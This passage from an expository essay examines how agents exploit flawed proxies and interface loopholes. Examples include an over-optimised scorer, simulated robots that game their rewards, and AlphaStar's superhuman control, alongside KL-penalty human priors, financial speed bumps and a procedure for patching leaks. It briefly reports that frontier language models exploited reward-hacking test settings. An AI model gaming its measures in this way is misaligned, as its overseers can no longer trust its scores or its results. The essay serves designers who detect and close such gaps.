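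*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with just three possible answers to a question. A program produces a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time, and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed scorer rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. If the program makes several attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, the results are:

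| Attempts | Chance of keeping the bad answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Letting a program make a few attempts improves its answers, because the scorer rates good answers above mediocre ones. With many attempts, the program almost always finds a bad answer that the scorer overrates. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. Even a proxy that conveys little information about the true reward can improve on present results if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, but a sufficiently capable agent that pursues such a proxy causes a catastrophe.

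A designer who relies on weak training loses this protection when training improves. The models studied in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) weren't powerful enough to actively manipulate their measure, so the paper warned against extrapolating its results to models that do. By 2026, every model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested exploited most of their eight settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often.

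Better training can also change an agent's behavior abruptly. Skalse and colleagues mention Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulated running robot. An improved training method taught it to cartwheel, which worked so much better than its earlier gaits that it broke the simulator.

Weak training does not necessarily favor the intended skill. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what the experimenter wanted, and when it is, even a weak search may find the loophole first. Other loopholes take longer to find. When a bug disabled the main motor of a simulated robot arm, evolution took five times as long as before but still found a way for the arm to reach its targets. The arm turned its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, and the momentum swung the whole robot around.

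## Whether successive patches can close the gap

After AlphaStar's first matches, DeepMind more than halved the number of actions it could take in five seconds and made it use a camera. Each change was a *patch*, a constraint that a designer adds after seeing an unwanted strategy. A designer who keeps patching hopes to run out of *leaks*, ways of winning that the constraints permit and the designer doesn't want. Whether this can work depends on what "closing the gap" means:

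- No leak exists.
- No leak turns up with the training method in use.
- No remaining leak matters to the result.

### No leak exists

To be certain that no leak exists, a designer would have to rule out every unwanted policy the interface permits. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, according to Vinyals and colleagues, and a game lasts thousands of steps, so nobody can check the policies one by one.

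A designer can prove that a limit on a single channel holds. If a queue holds every action for 200 milliseconds, no policy can respond to a surprise sooner, however well it is trained. If the designer can list all the channels, the same approach works for each of them. But an agent with every mechanical channel capped might still win through a bug, like the tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents. To rule that out, the designer needs a definition of the intended skill that sorts every policy into wanted or unwanted, and nobody has one for "winning by planning".

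A proof about one version of a game also may not hold for the next. AlphaStar learned from replays of StarCraft II versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6 and played its ladder games on version 4.9.3. Blizzard changed the set of maps a few weeks before the test, so DeepMind used only the four maps that remained from the old set.

### No leak turns up

This standard is much easier to meet, because it covers only the strategies that one training method finds. If the designer stops training before release, the agent can't learn new ones. But the result may not hold under a better training method, and it depends on a test that can detect leaks.

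Clean tests also can't rule out a leak. If n independent training runs produce no leak, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of such runs would produce one. After 30 clean runs, the true leak rate could still be 10%.

### No remaining leak matters

Here the designer picks a margin, such as three percentage points of win rate, and accepts any leak that adds less than that. To measure a leak, the designer retrains the agent without it and compares the two win rates. If both agents win about half their games, each must play roughly 2,200 games to bring the standard error of the difference down to 1.5 points.

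Programs can easily play enough games against each other to measure small differences in win rate, but people can't. Each of the final AlphaStar agents played 30 ladder games, which leaves a standard error of up to 9 percentage points on its win rate alone. A leak that works only on people, such as attacks too fast for them to follow, could have a large effect and still go undetected in so few games.

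Leaks can also substitute for each other. In the ten-unit example, capping precision weakened the agent only when speed was capped too. A designer who tested the precision cap alone would have concluded that precision didn't matter.

### What each patch costs

There is good reason for optimism, because designers usually notice the most damaging leaks first, so later ones should matter less. Suppose that successive leaks are worth 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points of win rate, and so on, and that each patch harms intended play as much as a 2-point leak. The designer should patch the first three and stop, which leaves leaks worth 2.5 points in total.

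AlphaStar is an encouraging case because TLO stopped finding its control superhuman after one round of changes. Another is GIGAFLOW, a self-driving system described by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Its designers needed nine individually tuned reward terms and random variation in the simulations to get naturalistic and cautious driving. This approach worked, though Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues criticize it as laborious and brittle.

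A pessimist would reply that closing some leaks can make the others more valuable. When a designer closes two of them, the agent moves its effort to the third, which may then be worth 8 points instead of 2.5. Each patch can also block play that the designer wanted. The Melee agent of Firoiu and colleagues couldn't act any less often without losing the short hop, and a StarCraft cap that prevents superhuman bursts may also prevent a clever attack in three places at once. If each patch removes 5% of the remaining plans that the designer wanted, ten patches remove 40% of the original set and twenty remove 64%.

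Successive patches seem likely to close the gap for a finished agent with few kinds of input in a game that no longer changes, but much less likely to do so for a language-model agent that can write programs.

### Keeping the agent close to human play

A designer can train the agent to stay close to human behavior in general instead of listing each leak. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation version. Vinyals and colleagues attribute to this pull towards human behavior, called the *human prior*, the fact that the agent apparently didn't exploit the extra abilities its interface gave it, such as selecting any of its units anywhere on the map.

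The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If π(a) is the agent's probability of taking action a in some situation and τ(a) is the imitation version's, then

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

summed over all the actions. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same, and otherwise positive. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) subtracts λ times this divergence from the agent's reward, where λ sets the strength of the pull. For a single decision, the best policy is then

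π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the reward that the agent expects after action a.

The formula shows that the prior doesn't rule out a leak. Suppose people make one move 999 times in 1,000 and another only once. The agent will make the rare move as often as the common one if the rare move is worth 6.9λ more. If a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and λ is 0.01, the rare move has to raise the chance of winning by about 7 percentage points. With λ at 0.1, the required increase is 69 points.

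The penalty above, D(π ‖ τ), mainly punishes the agent for doing what people don't do. Cornelisse and colleagues reverse the order of the two policies and use D(τ ‖ π), which mainly punishes the agent for giving up what people do. If the agent makes each of the two moves half the time, the penalty before multiplying by λ is 2.76 with D(π ‖ τ) and 0.69 with D(τ ‖ π). D(π ‖ τ) is therefore the better choice for discouraging leaks.

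Vinyals and colleagues tested how much human data helped, using the same short training runs as in their experiment on action limits:

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's "Very Easy" opponent, which scored 418. Reinforcement learning without the penalty scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone, and adding the penalty raised the score by another 380.

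The ratings are strong evidence that human data made AlphaStar better, but they don't show that it kept the agent from exploiting its interface. To test that, DeepMind would have had to compare how agents with and without the penalty selected and targeted units. The first AlphaStar is evidence against relying on the prior alone. Its designers say it already had a similar penalty, yet it still produced the bursts that won its fights against MaNa. Pulling back one wounded stalker is an ordinary human action, so a penalty on each decision may do little to stop an agent from doing it twenty times in a row without a mistake.

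Later work has used human priors to make agents easier for people to play or drive alongside. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that in chess, Go, Diplomacy and the cooperative card game Hanabi, searching for good moves with a penalty for departing from human play produced more humanlike play than imitation alone and brought the agents closer to expert strength.

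Cornelisse and colleagues trained simulated drivers who scored a point for reaching their destination and lost one for crashing or leaving the road. An agent trained with this reward might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. The researchers tested the drivers among cars that replayed recorded human trips. These cars couldn't react to the agent, so the test doesn't show how real drivers would respond. Drivers trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of trips. A prior based on 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 0.7%, but the share of trips in which they left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, so the overall success rate stayed at about 97%.

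An agent trained to imitate people also picks up their bad habits, such as AlphaStar's spam clicking. Designers can reduce this by choosing which players it imitates. Janati and colleagues continued training their small Melee model on wins by higher-ranked players, then had it copy a larger model trained in the same way. The small model won 69.7% of its benchmark games before any reinforcement learning. A larger model trained only on the general collection won 45.4%, even though it predicted the inputs of players in general more accurately.

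The prior may also keep an agent from discovering strategies that people haven't thought of. In AlphaStar's short runs, human data clearly helped more than it hindered. But self-play without human data has produced superhuman agents in Go and chess, so a prior may become a handicap once an agent has enough training to explore by itself. The designer can weaken the prior at that point, but this also makes leaks easier to exploit.

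### Taking away the reward for speed

Another approach is to change the game so that speed no longer decides who wins. If StarCraft ran at a quarter of its normal speed, a person's 250-millisecond reaction would take up 63 milliseconds of game time. Someone who gives 300 commands a minute could give 1,200 per minute of game time. The agent would be as fast as before, but people would have time to match much of what its speed lets it do.

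A turn-based game goes further. In the board game Diplomacy, players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, so an agent gains nothing by finishing first. The designer doesn't have to measure reaction times, choose a cap or look for bursts. But converting a real-time game to turns makes it a different game. Turn-based StarCraft would no longer test whether a player can make good decisions quickly, which many players consider part of its strategy.

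Financial exchanges have a similar problem with speed, and economists have studied several solutions. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Traders called market makers post prices at which they will buy or sell a stock. When news changes the stock's value, a market maker rushes to withdraw the old price while other traders rush to trade at it. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, explain that if N equally fast traders react, including the market maker, one of the others gets there first with probability (N − 1)/N. With ten traders, the market maker loses 90% of the time. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a measurement that such races make up about 20% of trading volume in the stocks of the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies.

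Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. A trader who is 0.1 milliseconds faster than a market maker would benefit only if news arrived in a particular 0.1-millisecond stretch just before the auction, which would happen one time in a thousand. Otherwise, traders would have to compete on price.

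Some exchanges instead use a *speed bump*, a short delay on incoming orders. Like a constant action delay, a bump that applies to everyone leaves the order of arrival unchanged. In a laboratory market in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019), participants invested as much in fast technology with such a bump as without one. Bumps that delayed only some orders reduced investment by 20%.

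A random delay doesn't solve the problem either. A patent application, *Ideal latency floor*, notes that conventional mechanisms for shuffling orders leave faster traders with an advantage. If each order gets a random delay of between 0 and 10 milliseconds, a trader who is 1 millisecond faster still goes first about 60% of the time.

The most direct evidence on batching comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange held an auction every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Using South Korean stocks as a comparison, Indriawan and colleagues found that trading volume, trading costs and market makers' losses to better-informed or faster traders all rose after the switch. In less frequently traded stocks, other savings canceled out the extra losses. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) used Hong Kong as the comparison and found that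 costs fell, with narrower gaps between buying and selling prices. Citadel Securities is a high-speed market maker, so it has an interest in continuous trading. Both studies rely on a single switch at the start of the pandemic, so neither can settle the question.

Slowing one exchange could also send fast traders to another, much as a capped agent moves its effort elsewhere. Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, describe a model that predicts this, along with better prices on the slowed exchange and worse prices on its rival. Contrary to the prediction about the rival, Le Moign (2024), in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, found that trading conditions improved on both exchanges after the German exchange Eurex introduced a speed bump for options in 2019. Aramian and Comerton-Forde consider the effect of speed bumps on whole markets unresolved, partly because most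 of the exchanges that have tried them are small.

*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) lists forced waiting and uncertainty about whether an order will go through among batching's own drawbacks. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), prices go out of date if the interval between batches is too long, and races persist if it is too short. A game designer faces the same choice when setting the length of a turn, since long turns remove the need to adapt quickly.

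A designer can also redirect the competition. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) studies Arbitrum, a blockchain network that began to auction a 200-millisecond head start. Traders had been sending many copies of the same transaction, hoping one would arrive first. After the auctions began, they sent fewer copies and competed more through bids, and the network's revenue rose compared with similar networks.

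### Searching for leaks before release

Designers can also look for leaks before anyone else finds them. AlphaStar's training used "main exploiters", which trained to beat the current main agents, and "league exploiters", which looked for strategies that no agent in the league could handle. When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached its time limit, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation version so that it could look for new strategies.

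The main agents then practiced most against the opponents that gave them the most trouble. If an agent beat an opponent in a share x of their games, the chance of meeting that opponent again was proportional to

(1 − x)^p

With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beat 10% of the time came up 81 times as often as one it beat 90% of the time. If opponents had been chosen evenly, the agent could have ignored a strong but rare counter-strategy. The two kinds of exploiter added 284 rating points to the main agents, and main exploiters accounted for 153 of them.

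These exploiters searched for weaknesses in the agent, not in its constraints, so an exploiter that won through superhuman control would have counted as a success. To find gaps in the constraints, a designer could give a test agent a plan that would lose if a human played it, and let the agent learn only how to control its units. If the agent still beats strong opponents, its control is making up for the bad plan.

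Human testers should search too, because they try things that programs don't. People on the public ladder found blunders that AlphaStar's exploiters had failed to remove. Two separate teams can also estimate roughly how many leaks they have both missed. Suppose that one team finds 12 leaks and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's leaks, so its 10 are probably about half of all the leaks. That makes about 20 in total, of which the teams have found 16 and missed 4. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

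### A procedure for setting limits

A designer could combine these methods as follows:

1. *Choose a measure of the intended skill.* In StarCraft, it might be how often the agent changes its army after scouting a different enemy. Without such a measure, the designer can only tune the win rate.
2. *Vary each limit separately.* Five limits at five settings, with three training runs each, take 75 runs. Testing every combination would take 9,375.
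3. *Plot the win rate against each limit*, using the same opponents throughout and including people where possible.
4. *Inspect how the play changed*, especially the speed, accuracy and reaction times in fights.
5. *Tighten the limits in pairs* to find channels that substitute for each other. Five limits form ten pairs, so this takes another 30 runs at one setting per pair.
6. *Search for leaks* with test agents and people, patch the most valuable one, and repeat the affected tests.

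The shape of each plot suggests what to check next:

| Win rate as the limit tightens | Likely reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stays level | The agent doesn't need the channel or can replace it | Whether tightening a second limit changes the result |
| Falls | The agent depends on the channel | Whether it lost precise control or the ability to carry out good plans |
| Rises, then falls | Looser limits made training less effective | Whether longer training removes the rise |

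AlphaStar's ratings under different action limits followed the last pattern, and they suggest that DeepMind could have halved the normal limit without making the agent weaker against other programs.

The designer should set the stopping rule before seeing any results. It would be reasonable to stop when two searches in a row find no leak worth more than the chosen margin, or when the next patch would reduce the intended skill by more than the leak is worth. In the second case, the designer should report the remaining leak along with the agent's results. An update to the game, a new training method or a new kind of opponent is a reason to start testing again.
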